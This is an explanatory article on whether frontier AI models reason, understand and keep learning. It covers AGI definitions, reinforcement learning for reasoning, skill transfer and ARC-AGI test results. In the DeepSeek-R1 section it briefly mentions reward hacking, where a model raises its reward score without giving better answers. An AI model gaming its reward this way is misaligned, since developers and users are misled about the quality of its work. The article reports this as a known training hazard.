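# Do frontier AI models reason, understand and keep learning? The "proto-AGI" description examined

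## What the "proto-AGI" description claims, and how a frontier model is made

"Proto-AGI" is an informal name for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date, such as GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most or all cognitive tasks, though definitions differ. The prefix "proto" implies that a model is on the way to AGI but has not reached it. The full description claims that these models reason across many fields but do not truly understand what they say and do not keep learning after release.

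Those are three separate claims, and evidence for one gives little support to the others. The reasoning claim concerns performance, and researchers can test it with problems the model is unlikely to have seen before. The understanding claim concerns what lies behind that performance, and people disagree even about what would count as evidence for it. The learning claim is mostly about engineering, specifically whether interactions with users change the model in any lasting way. A person with severe amnesia can follow a conversation and reason about it well but remember none of it the next day, so people too can reason and understand without lasting learning.

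### From "sparks" to "proto-AGI"

Much of this profile goes back to *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, a March 2023 paper about GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. Bubeck, Chandrasekaran and colleagues at Microsoft Research tested an early, text-only version before its release. Because GPT-4 might have seen standard benchmark questions in training, they made up unusual tasks instead. They asked it for a proof that there are infinitely many primes, with every line rhyming, and for a stable way to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail. They also had it draw a unicorn by writing code in TikZ, a language for technical figures, then deleted the lines for the horn and asked it to put the horn back. Other trials covered programming, medicine, law and stories about people with false beliefs.

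"Sparks" concludes from the breadth of GPT-4's results that the model could reasonably count as an early but incomplete version of an AGI system. It takes its definition of intelligence from a 1994 statement by a group of psychologists, which included reasoning, planning, abstract thought, grasping complex ideas and learning from experience. GPT-4 did well on several of these and poorly on planning, and it arguably could not learn from experience at all, because nothing updated the model between sessions. The paper lists continual learning among the model's gaps, along with long-term memory, calibrated confidence, planning and consistency. Continual learning is the ability to gain knowledge and skill from a stream of experience while keeping what came before. The paper also describes its method as subjective and informal.

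The *Sparks* paper did not, however, say that understanding was missing. Its writers hoped readers would wonder how much more there is to true understanding than the kind of improvising GPT-4 did. The "proto-AGI" description therefore combines two of the paper's findings with a third claim that its writers resisted, and that claim needs its own evidence.

There is also no agreed test for when a model qualifies for the label. Stefan Bauschard (2026), in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, published in his education newsletter the day after Astra's launch, called the model "Proto-AGI". His summary credits Astra with major advances in agency, computer use, rapid learning, persistent reasoning and "symbolic world modeling". He says the public evidence does not yet show robust human-level intelligence across the whole range of real life, open-ended invention, or superiority at most economically valuable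 work. This weighing is reasonable, but it doesn't specify how many advances would qualify a model as "proto-AGI" or how many gaps would disqualify it. It also differs from the three-part profile, because Bauschard counts fast learning and a kind of world modelling among Astra's strengths, while the profile lists two absences in those areas.

### Three definitions of AGI

Some of the vagueness comes from the term "AGI" itself. The Science News article *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky* recounts that the term at first covered any task a person could do, including making coffee or fixing a car. When robotics fell behind computing, most of the field narrowed it to tasks done at a computer, and more recently to only the economically valuable ones. Three definitions are now the most widely used, and they give the missing abilities very different weight.

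OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". By this definition, a system qualifies by the work it can do, whether or not it understands anything. An inability to keep learning matters only to the extent that it limits that work.

François Chollet, the AI researcher who devised the ARC-AGI puzzle tests, defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, taking into account what its makers built in, how much experience it has had and how much the new task differs from earlier ones. On this view, skill alone is weak evidence of intelligence, because developers can produce it with unlimited training data. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, accordingly defines AGI as a system that matches the learning efficiency of humans. But the definition doesn't specify where the learning must take place,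 and a model that picks up a game's rules within one session can score well even if it retains nothing afterwards.

The broadest of the three definitions, in *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025), is an AI that matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. The paper measures this with a test based on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human abilities, which psychologists developed from a century of test results. The test has ten components worth 10% each: vision, hearing, speed, mathematics, reading and writing, general knowledge, reasoning on the spot, working memory, and the storage and the retrieval of long-term memories. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5, released in 2025, scored 57%. "Storage" here means continually learning new information, so a model that can't do this cannot reach 100%, however well it does elsewhere. Physical skills and economic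 value do not count.

### The view that AGI is already here

Some people think the prefix "proto-" is out of date, including two executives with a commercial interest in saying so. At the Astra launch, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that people might one day date the arrival of AGI to this model, and closed with a welcome to "the AGI era", as Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). He was giving a personal opinion; Android Authority, in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026), noted that the company does not officially call Astra AGI. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the announcement, he agreed that the meaning of the term remains unsettled. Days after the launch, Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote that "AGI has arrived" in a post that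 also mentioned the 100,000 or so Nvidia processors behind Astra and 400,000 more to come. It was his second such declaration of the year, according to TechSpot (2026), and he had based the first on the popularity of AI agents.

The AGI Society, a research body with its own conference and journal, answered them on 10 September. In *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026), the Society pointed out that neither man had named a definition, a test or a threshold of evidence. Nvidia does define AGI, as top-tier scores on professional and standardised exams, as Fox Business noted in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*, but Huang's post did not use that definition. The Society wrote that no generally accepted empirical test for AGI exists, so it assessed Astra against the many tests that researchers have proposed. These range from Alan Turing's imitation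 game of 1950, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation, to a list of ten dissimilar tasks by Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, of which a system must complete eight. The Society had evidence on the imitation game only from earlier GPT models. Astra's high scores on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games without instructions, are relevant, but ARC Prize itself warns against reading them as proof of AGI.

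The Society also pointed out that one system can't necessarily do everything that several systems can do between them, which applies to almost any claim in this field. For example, OpenAI had just announced a proposed proof for a famous problem about fluid flow, but a stronger internal model had produced it, not Astra.

A more careful case that artificial general intelligence had arrived appeared seven months earlier, before Astra existed. *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026), a comment in *Nature* by four scholars from philosophy, linguistics and computer science, defines general intelligence as breadth across many domains with real depth in each. Erika Johnson, writing for the University of California, describes the three tiers of evidence they used. The lowest requires literacy and adequate conversation, the next requires olympiad gold medals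 and doctoral-level problem solving in several fields, and the highest requires revolutionary scientific discoveries. They held that frontier models had reached the lower two tiers, and that hardly any human reaches the highest. In their view, general intelligence doesn't require perfection, a body or a human-like design. They also argued that because people credit one another with understanding based on behaviour, without looking inside anyone's head, they should judge machines the same way.

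Philosophers objected at once, in the comments under Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*. Tim Maudlin replied that a large enough look-up table, with a stored answer for every possible input, could behave perfectly without any intelligence. He conceded that nobody could build such a table, but his argument still shows that how a system produces its answers is relevant evidence, and that ignoring it does not make an assessment fair. Daniel Story objected that the comment under discussion shifts its definition. It starts from a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can, he observed, but later dismisses the demand for tasks that involve a body as human-centred bias. The same worry applies to learning, since picking up a trade over several years is surely a cognitive task that people do.

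Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of claims made for language models, argues in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that benchmark results, even across many tasks, are not sufficient evidence of general intelligence. He cites studies in which systems with high scores reliably handle only a small fraction of the tasks in ordinary jobs.

Part of this disagreement is about what "AGI" means. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google, whom George Musser interviewed for *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, holds that AGI arrived with the first large language models, even though they performed poorly, because generality and level of ability are different dimensions. A pocket calculator is superhuman at one narrow task, while early chatbots were general despite being barely articulate. Anyone who accepts that usage can agree with every finding about what models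 lack and still call them AGI. The three claims in the "proto-AGI" profile are more useful to debate than the label because they are about how the models work.

### Tokens, weights and the training of a model

A language model works on tokens, which are whole words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Software splits text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary, typically of tens or hundreds of thousands of entries, and gives each token a number. The model is a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic operations. Training adjusts numbers in that chain called weights, and large models have many billions of them. Given a sequence of tokens, the network computes the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. To write, the software picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the sequence and runs the network again.

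Training begins with pretraining, in which the network practises this prediction on a very large collection of text. A single number, the loss, measures how badly it does:

L(θ) = −(1/T) · Σₜ log pθ(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Here θ is the set of all the weights, T is the number of tokens in the text, and the sum runs over every position t from 1 to T. The term pθ(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) is the probability the network gave to the token that actually came next, given all the tokens before it. A probability of 0.5 adds about 0.69 to the sum, a probability of 0.01 adds about 4.6, and a probability of 1 adds nothing. The training program calculates which small change to each weight would lower the loss, adjusts all the weights accordingly, and repeats this over trillions of tokens.

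The formula has no term for facts, logic or meaning. Agüera y Arcas argues that good prediction requires them anyway, because getting the physics right helps a model lower its loss on a physics textbook. But a low loss does not show how the network achieved it. A model may complete "17 × 24 =" correctly because its weights carry out something like multiplication, or because that line occurred often in the training text. Much of the dispute about understanding is over which of these happens, and how often.

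Pretraining produces a network that continues text. To turn it into an assistant, developers train it further on examples of good answers, on people's preferences between answers, and with reinforcement learning, which makes attempts that earn a reward more likely. In its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI credits the model to years of work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment, the effort to make a model act as its makers and users intend. According to Axios, the company also told reporters that this was its largest training run so far, on more than 100,000 processors, and that other models had a significant role in supervising it. All these stages change the model's weights, which normally stop changing at release.

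From then on a user can affect what the model does only through the context window, which is the text and other input the model can take into account at one time. In recent frontier models the window holds hundreds of thousands of tokens, and in some a million or more. In terms of the expression pθ(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁), there are two ways to alter what a model does, which are to change the weights θ or to change the tokens to the right of the bar. Suppose a shop revised its refund rules yesterday. An employee can paste the new rules into the conversation, and the model will probably apply them correctly for as long as they stay in the window. Researchers call this in-context learning. The weights do not change, so a new conversation without the pasted text starts without the new rules. Alternatively, an engineer can train the model further on the new rules. The model can then use them in every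 later conversation with that version, without their taking up room in the window, but the same weights also hold everything else the model can do, and adjusting them may damage some of it.

Commercial products make this difference hard for users to see. When a chatbot seems to remember what someone told it last month, it is usually because its harness, the software around the model, saved a note and put it back into the context window.

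## How training produces step-by-step reasoning

A language model chooses each token by running its input through a fixed number of layers, usually between a few dozen and a little over a hundred. Each layer works on the output of the one before. The model uses the same number of layers to complete "2 + 2 =" as to give the answer to a competition problem. If a calculation needs more dependent steps than the layers can carry out in sequence, the model can't finish it in one pass and can only produce a likely-looking answer.

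Writing out intermediate steps largely removes this limit. For 17 × 24, a model can write that 17 × 20 is 340, then that 17 × 4 is 68, then that the sum is 408. Each line is easy to predict from the lines above it, and later passes can read 340 and 68 from the input instead of working them out again. To write a solution of 5,000 tokens, the network runs 5,000 times in a row. Researchers call these written steps a chain of thought. In 2022 they found that a few worked examples in the prompt, or just the phrase "Let's think step by step", made models much better at complex tasks, as *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) recounts.

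But a wrong step also becomes input for everything the model writes after it. Prompting gets a model to write steps, but it doesn't ensure that the steps are correct or that the model goes back when one fails. Developers now train models directly for both.

### One round of reinforcement learning

The method is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which the model is rewarded when a program confirms that its result is correct. The Chinese company DeepSeek published the best-known documented case in January 2025. Its researchers started from a pretrained model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, and gave it no example solutions because they suspected that human ways of reasoning would limit what it could find. They called the resulting model DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

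Each training step used 32 questions. The model wrote 16 attempts at each, at first up to 32,768 tokens long, and the random choice of tokens made the attempts differ. A program then compared each final answer with the known one, or ran the model's code against test cases. (An equally weighted reward for putting the reasoning between the required tags is left out of the example below.)

The next calculation scores each attempt against the other attempts at the same question:

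Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

Here rᵢ is the reward for attempt i, G is the number of attempts, std is the standard deviation of their rewards, and Aᵢ is the advantage. Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are right and get a reward of 1, and the rest get 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right attempt has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. A single success among 16 would have an advantage of about +3.87, so rare successes get a large weight in training. If all 16 attempts fail or all succeed, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

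The training program then adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the tokens in attempts with a positive advantage and lower it for the others. A cap limits the effect of any one update, and a penalty reduces how far the model drifts from a reference copy of itself. DeepSeek replaced the reference copy with the latest version of the model every 400 steps in a run of 10,400 steps.

Nobody grades the reasoning itself, so training reinforces a mistaken line in a successful attempt as much as the line that solved the problem. Comparing attempts at the same question corrects for some of this. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) show in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* that the update then strengthens whatever is more common in successes than in failures, and weakens whatever is more common in failures. When they instead trained a model to imitate only its successful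 attempts, it also learned many invalid steps that happened to occur in them.

R1-Zero's first-try accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. It reached 86.7% when the researchers took the most common answer from several attempts. Its solutions also grew longer, though no reward depended on length, and more of them went back over earlier steps or tried a second approach. Accuracy and length both jumped when the researchers doubled the token limit at step 8,200, which fits the idea that the model does more computation when it writes more.

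### Whether the training creates ability

*DeepSeek-R1* presents this as a model developing advanced strategies by itself. A less exciting possibility is that the pretrained model could already solve many of these problems, but only once in a while. To tell the two apart, researchers use a measure called pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right. If p is the chance of success on one attempt and the attempts are independent, then

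pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A model that solves a problem in 2% of its attempts has about an 87% chance of solving it at least once in 100 attempts (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰), a measure called pass@100. If training then raises its first-try success rate to 60%, the model has become more reliable at something it could already do, though users will see what looks like a new skill. Better evidence of a new ability would be a problem that the model failed in hundreds or thousands of attempts before training and can solve afterwards.

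Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, made this comparison on mathematics, programming and visual problems, using open models with 7 to 32 billion weights, mostly from the Qwen2.5 family. The trained models did better on the first try, but the base models (the same models before reinforcement learning) caught up and overtook them when each had tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. In one training run, first-try accuracy on the training questions rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share of problems solved within 256 attempts (pass@256) fell. Yue and colleagues concluded that the training makes solutions the base model can already produce more frequent, but loses some of the rare ones. Distillation,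 in which a model trains on solutions written by a stronger model, did widen the range of problems the model could solve.

The base models' correct answers don't seem to be just luck. Lucky guesses are possible on AIME, where answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a thousand blind guesses would include the right one about 63% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the chains of thought for the hardest problems by hand. The base model had at least one valid chain for 24 of the 25 hard questions it answered in a set of school-level word problems, and for 5 of the 6 AIME problems they could judge. These samples are small, but the programming results support the same conclusion, because code rarely passes a full set of tests by chance.

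Mingjie Liu and colleagues published the best-known reply, ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning), later in 2025. According to *The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025), they argue that the narrowing appears in specialised fields where the base model was already well trained, and that this kind of training can greatly extend reasoning in others. ProRL trains for many more steps on more varied tasks, and periodically resets the reference copy so that the penalty for drifting from it doesn't hold the model near its starting point. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) reports that ProRL produced sustained gains on some hard programming and unfamiliar tasks but plateaued on others.

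Wu and colleagues, some of whom had worked on ProRL, compared its released 1.5-billion-weight models with their base model, giving each at least 1,024 attempts per question. The second ProRL version solved 48 questions that the base model never solved, but failed on 175 that the base model did solve. Sampling luck would have affected both counts about equally, so most of the difference is probably real. On a set of hard graph-colouring puzzles, first-try accuracy rose from 12% to 96%, but both models reached 100% with 2,048 attempts, much as in the 2% example. On a few other tasks, the ProRL model stayed ahead even at the largest number of attempts. Training had apparently enabled the model to solve some new problems, though fewer than it could no longer solve.

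*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) helps to explain why losses can outnumber gains. If a model gets one of its eight training attempts at a question right, that success rate already makes pass@256 practically 100%. More training on the question can't raise pass@256, but it still concentrates the model on the solutions it already produces most often and reduces variety. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 20 passes through a set of mathematics problems. On two harder benchmarks, the last 15 passes raised average first-try accuracy only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

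After the same run, the model solved some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts, but it failed a larger number that the base model had solved. When the researchers trained only on questions with no successes so far, pass@256 rose above the base model's on the harder benchmarks. They penalised failures directly instead of comparing them with a group average, so the model could still learn from a group in which every attempt failed. A falling pass@256 therefore doesn't show that a model has learned nothing new, which weakens the main inference that Yue and colleagues drew from it.

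Forgetting may also explain why ProRL and its critics got different results. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, trained a Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion weights on hard mathematics problems only. As training continued, the model solved more problems that the base model could not, but it also forgot how to solve more of the easy ones. On a benchmark that mixes both kinds, the losses can hide the gains. The base model solved few unfamiliar puzzles to begin with, so there is less for it to forget on those.

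The effect of reinforcement learning also depends on the training that comes before it. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), reinforcement learning widened the range of problems the model could solve when it started directly from a pretraining checkpoint. If the model had already trained on written solutions to the same questions, reinforcement learning improved only its reliability.

The clearest evidence for new ability comes from a small network whose pretraining Abdulsalam and colleagues controlled completely. They taught it to rewrite strings of symbols one rule at a time, then rewarded it only for reaching the right final symbol in a valid format within 256 tokens. The harder problems were too long to solve one rule at a time within that limit, so the model needed shortcuts. At the two hardest levels, the pretrained model solved none of the 32 problems even with 1,024 attempts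 at each. After the reward training, it could solve problems at these levels within 16 attempts. It had learned to combine steps. For example, one rule turns "ae" into "c" and another turns "bc" into "a", and the model began to rewrite "bae" directly as "a", which was not among the single steps in its pretraining data. The researchers report a similar effect in Qwen3-4B, an ordinary pretrained language model, on simplifying logic circuits.

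The fused steps are new, but the model built them from rules it already knew. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that even making known steps more reliable can amount to a new capability. If a model gets each step of a 20-step solution right 70% of the time, it completes the whole solution about once in 1,250 attempts. If training raises each step to 95%, it succeeds 36% of the time. The model can then solve problems it practically could not solve before, even though each step has only become more reliable. The dispute is therefore partly about whether to judge capability by individual steps or by finished problems.

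However, the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) notes that this family of methods can make no progress if the base model cannot produce any right answers. A language model normally gives every possible text some probability above zero, so in practice the limit is whether a right answer turns up among the attempts the developer can run.

Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, got past this limit with a teacher's help. In each of three rounds, they picked 20 problems near or just beyond what the model could solve in 256 attempts, trained the model on the teacher's solutions, and then resumed reinforcement learning. Averaged over five models, pass@256 ended 9.8 percentage points above the base models, while ordinary training lowered it by 0.5 points. Since the teacher supplied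 the missing ideas, the result fits Yue and colleagues' finding about distillation and doesn't show that reinforcement learning alone would have found those ideas.

On balance, the standard recipe seems mostly to make existing ability more reliable. It can also build new procedures from familiar steps, especially when training concentrates on problems the model can't yet solve. The evidence comes from small open models, mostly with 1.5 to 32 billion weights. Checking this conclusion on a model such as GPT-6 Astra would require the version from before reinforcement learning, which the leading companies generally don't release.

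### Why skill is uneven

This training method explains much of why a model can be excellent at competition mathematics and mediocre elsewhere. It requires questions that the model sometimes gets right, a program that can recognise a right answer, and many attempts at each question. Mathematics and programming meet all these requirements, but no program can simply check an essay against a correct answer.

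DeepSeek ran into the problem with R1-Zero, which was weak at writing and at open-ended questions. It also sometimes mixed English and Chinese in one solution. To make the released model, R1, the researchers added training on written examples, including some unrelated to reasoning. They also added rewards from neural networks trained to score how helpful or safe an answer was. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that they used these preference scores only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps because longer use could lead to reward hacking, where a model raises its score without giving better answers. Developers therefore can't usefully train for as long against a weaker check.

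Training may need more than a good way to check results. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, a June 2026 essay mainly about learning after release, the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel argues that a field must also be "grindable". He means that a model can easily make many attempts in parallel, using a simulator that always restarts from the same state. When a model operates a computer through its screen, for example, a program can easily check whether an order went through, yet he found progress much slower than in coding. Developers can give a thousand agents identical copies of a software project, but they can't send a thousand agents through the same Amazon checkout, because Amazon would detect and block them. They can build imitation websites instead, but that takes a lot of work. Training a model to run a business or win an election is harder still, since the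 result may take years and nobody can replay the events with one decision changed.

This matters because the advantage formula compares each attempt with the group's average, which is a fair standard only if every attempt faced the same situation. A politician's one campaign provides no group to average over. Patel's example is less decisive, however, because he mentions other likely reasons for the slow progress, including a shortage of good visual data in pretraining. He also expected imitation websites to bring rapid improvement once models could build them, and by September Bauschard was listing computer use among Astra's major advances. The argument is more convincing for businesses and elections, which developers can't copy in this way.

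In *Large Language Models Are General — But Not That General*, the AI researcher and teacher Andrew Ng describes the same unevenness from the developers' side. When a company wants its model to know a particular programming language or a niche in finance, its researchers may have to find or generate a lot of text on it, then clean it, remove duplicates and paraphrase it. When they want the model to use a web browser, they may build many simulated environments where it can practise a narrow set of tasks. Ng notes that people generalise to far more tasks from far less practice. On this account, a model's strengths depend partly on where its developers spent their effort. Ng reports no experiment. He expects the limited generalisation that models show to keep helping.

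Experiments suggest that skills carry over only in part, even between closely related tasks. If they carried over freely, enough practice at mathematics and code would improve everything else, and neither argument would matter much. In *OMEGA* (2025), models trained on separate mathematical skills often scored above 69% on each, but in almost all cases they failed to generalise to problems that required two of them together. On problems that called for a new kind of solution, accuracy mostly stayed near zero. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reports weak transfer from basic operations on data structures to tasks that needed an operation the model had not practised. Gains were also modest when the researchers put the practised tasks into everyday language, even though the underlying problems were of the same kind.

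Other experiments found better transfer when the new task was a longer combination of familiar parts. In *Composition-RL* (2026), a 4-billion-weight model trained on linked pairs of questions reached 69% accuracy on chains of three, compared with about 40% when trained on the original questions. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, used the Countdown puzzle, in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Their models could handle more numbers than they had trained on and unfamiliar arrangements of the arithmetic, though some arrangements stayed difficult. But models may need to be taught to combine skills. In *Select and Improve* (2026), reinforcement learning extended a model's ability from two-part problems to chains of three to five parts only if the model had seen some two-part examples beforehand. Without those examples,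 reinforcement learning brought no improvement, even though the model had each separate skill.

There is less evidence across whole fields. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* cites a finding that chains of thought learned through this training help much less with general question answering than with problems whose answers a program can check. This finding supports both Patel and Ng, at least for the models tested so far.

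These experiments don't settle what happens at the scale of a frontier model, because many of them trained small models on a few kinds of task. Patel says the leading companies are betting that training on millions of tasks in thousands of environments will produce general problem-solving, and he considers the outcome an open question. He sees a hint that transfer is limited in a remark by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that models may do worse on inputs longer than those they trained on. Patel admits he may be reading too much into the remark, and he probably is, since a problem with input length says little about whether practice at coding helps with politics. Outsiders also rarely know which tasks a frontier model practised, so when it does well in a supposedly untrained field, they often can't tell whether the skill transferred or the developers had trained for it.

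## How models perform on games and puzzles they have not seen

To test whether a skill has transferred, researchers need problems that developers could not have trained for. Ordinary exams rarely qualify, because once their questions are on the web, they may end up in a model's pretraining data, often with worked answers. Researchers call this contamination, and it means a high score could come from memory as easily as from reasoning. A right answer to a new problem is better evidence of reasoning, because the model has less to recall. But newness is a matter of degree, because a model trained on thousands of similar problems may only need to repeat a familiar method.

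The ARC-AGI tests are the best-known attempt to deal with this. In keeping with Chollet's emphasis on acquiring new skills, each puzzle or game has its own rules, which the test-taker has to discover.

### ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2

An ARC-AGI-1 puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, each with an input and an output, and the test-taker has to produce the output for one more input. In a simple puzzle, the inputs might contain green outlines on a black background, some closed and some with a gap, and the outputs might be identical except that the closed outlines are filled with yellow. The test-taker has to work out that only closed outlines are filled, then apply that rule to a new grid where the outlines have different sizes and positions. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation's paper on its newest test, reports that people need about 30 seconds per ARC-AGI-1 puzzle.

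Chollet published ARC-AGI-1 in 2019, and for about five years language models made little progress on it while their scores on other tests kept rising. The breakthrough came with OpenAI's o1 and o3, which write a chain of thought before they answer. In March 2026, the newest models without that step still did poorly. The contrast is some evidence that writing out the steps helps models solve the puzzles and that they aren't simply recalling answers.

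ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, uses the same kind of grid but requires several operations in sequence. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) explains that each operation depends on the result of the previous one, so it is practically impossible to guess the output without carrying them all out. In the outline example, the fill colour might depend on each shape's size, and the filled shapes might then have to slide to the edge that matches their colour. People take about 300 seconds. The winner of the 2025 competition, a small model with special training, scored 24%. By July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had reached 90.4% on ARC-AGI-2 and 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*.

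The foundation doubts that scores on these two tests show as much general reasoning as they seem to. It keeps the official test puzzles private, which makes it hard for a model to memorise the answers. However, a developer can have a model invent similar puzzles, check its solutions with a program and train it on the successful reasoning. After millions of these, the training data contains puzzles that closely resemble the private ones. As evidence, *ARC-AGI-3* describes a test of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The prompt showed the grids as numbers and did not mention ARC-AGI or say which number stood for which colour, but the model's reasoning correctly treated 3 as green and 6 as magenta. Its training data therefore very probably included ARC material, which is unsurprising for a well-known public test. This doesn't show that Google deliberately prepared the model for the test, or how much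 of its score depended on such preparation.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the grids with 135 small games. The model receives each screen as text describing a grid of 64 by 64 cells, each in one of 16 colours. It replies by pressing one of up to five keys, clicking a cell or choosing undo, and then receives the next screen. Nothing moves between turns, so quick reactions don't help. The instructions tell the model that it is playing a game and that its goal is to win, but not what winning involves.

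The model has to work out the controls and the goal by experiment. It might press a key, see one block move and conclude that it controls the block. If a shape elsewhere on the screen matches the block, it might guess that the two belong together. The only confirmation is that the next level begins. The first level is deliberately easy, and later levels combine ideas from earlier ones. The designers avoid letters, numbers, recognisable objects and conventions such as green for "go", so that outside knowledge doesn't help. Players need only basic ideas, such as that objects persist, that things fall and bounce, and that some objects pursue goals.

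The foundation tested 486 members of the public in San Francisco on 414 candidate games. The testers had no instructions either, could attempt each game only once and normally had to stop after 20 minutes. Ten people tried each game, and the designers considered it for the test only if at least two finished every level. ARC Prize's claim that humans can solve 100% of the games means that some people solved each one, and a typical person would not necessarily solve them all. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the official gameplay records that the average tester scored 48%. OpenAI has an interest in a low human figure, but the estimate is plausible because the scoring compares everyone with people who finished the level.

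The score for a level is

S = (h / a)²

Here a is the number of actions the model took, and h is the human baseline, the median number of actions among the people who finished that level. If the baseline is 20 actions, a model that finishes in 25 actions scores (20/25)², or 64%, and one that takes 40 actions scores 25%. The foundation stops a run at five times the baseline, or 100 actions in this example, where finishing would earn only 4%. An unfinished level scores zero. A model that beats the baseline can earn up to 115%, which can make up for a slow level in the same game.

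Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first has a weight of 1 and the fifth a weight of 5. If a model matches the baseline on the first three, takes 25 actions instead of 20 on the fourth and never finishes the fifth, it scores (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 × 0.64) / 15, or about 57%. The total score is the average over all the games.

The squaring is meant to penalise trial and error. In a 2025 competition on an early version of the test, the two best entries tried as many actions as they could, hoping to find a winning combination, and the winner scored 12.58%. But the formula counts only moves in the game, so a model can write thousands of words of reasoning between moves without losing credit.

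### From 0.5% to 62.7% in six months

ARC Prize bases its official scores on 55 "semi-private" games, which it doesn't publish but has to send to developers' systems to test their models. When ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score, 0.50%. Some early reports, including The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, put Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview first with 0.37%. Those figures come from an earlier version of the scoring, which compared models with the second-best of ten players.

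Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose slowly at first and then very fast. GPT-5.5 scored 0.43%, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 1.5% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%, according to Alberto's newsletter post *OpenAI GPT-5.6*. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, which also gives it a second score of 99.9% on the same 55 games.

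### Why Astra has two scores

ARC Prize tested Astra with two harnesses. Astra normally writes private reasoning before it replies. The Standard harness discards that reasoning before the next move, so Astra can carry forward only what it wrote in its visible notes. The Provider Adapter harness keeps the private reasoning from one request to the next, in a form that ARC Prize can't read. It also uses compaction, which condenses a long history. Neither harness gives hints about the games.

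In July, OpenAI raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the 25 public games from 13.3% to 38.3% by keeping the model's earlier reasoning and replacing the official harness's cut-off on history with compaction. The model also produced only about a sixth as much output. Under the official harness, it could see past moves and short notes but not the plans behind them, so it had to interpret the game afresh at every move. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. One screen has 4,096 cells, so only about 40 screens fit, and a game can run to hundreds of moves.

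ARC Prize ran Astra at six settings for reasoning effort, which controls how much private reasoning the model does:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With its reasoning preserved, Astra did almost equally well at every effort setting. TNW notes in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that even at "none" it scored 34 points more than it did at maximum effort in the Standard harness. But the headline overstates the harness's role. GPT-5.6 Sol had the same two features in OpenAI's own harness and reached only 38.3%, on public games that ARC Prize considers easier. Preserving a model's reasoning can help only if the model has worked out something useful. TNW is right that the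 popular comparison between Astra's 99.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% is unfair, because the two models used different harnesses.

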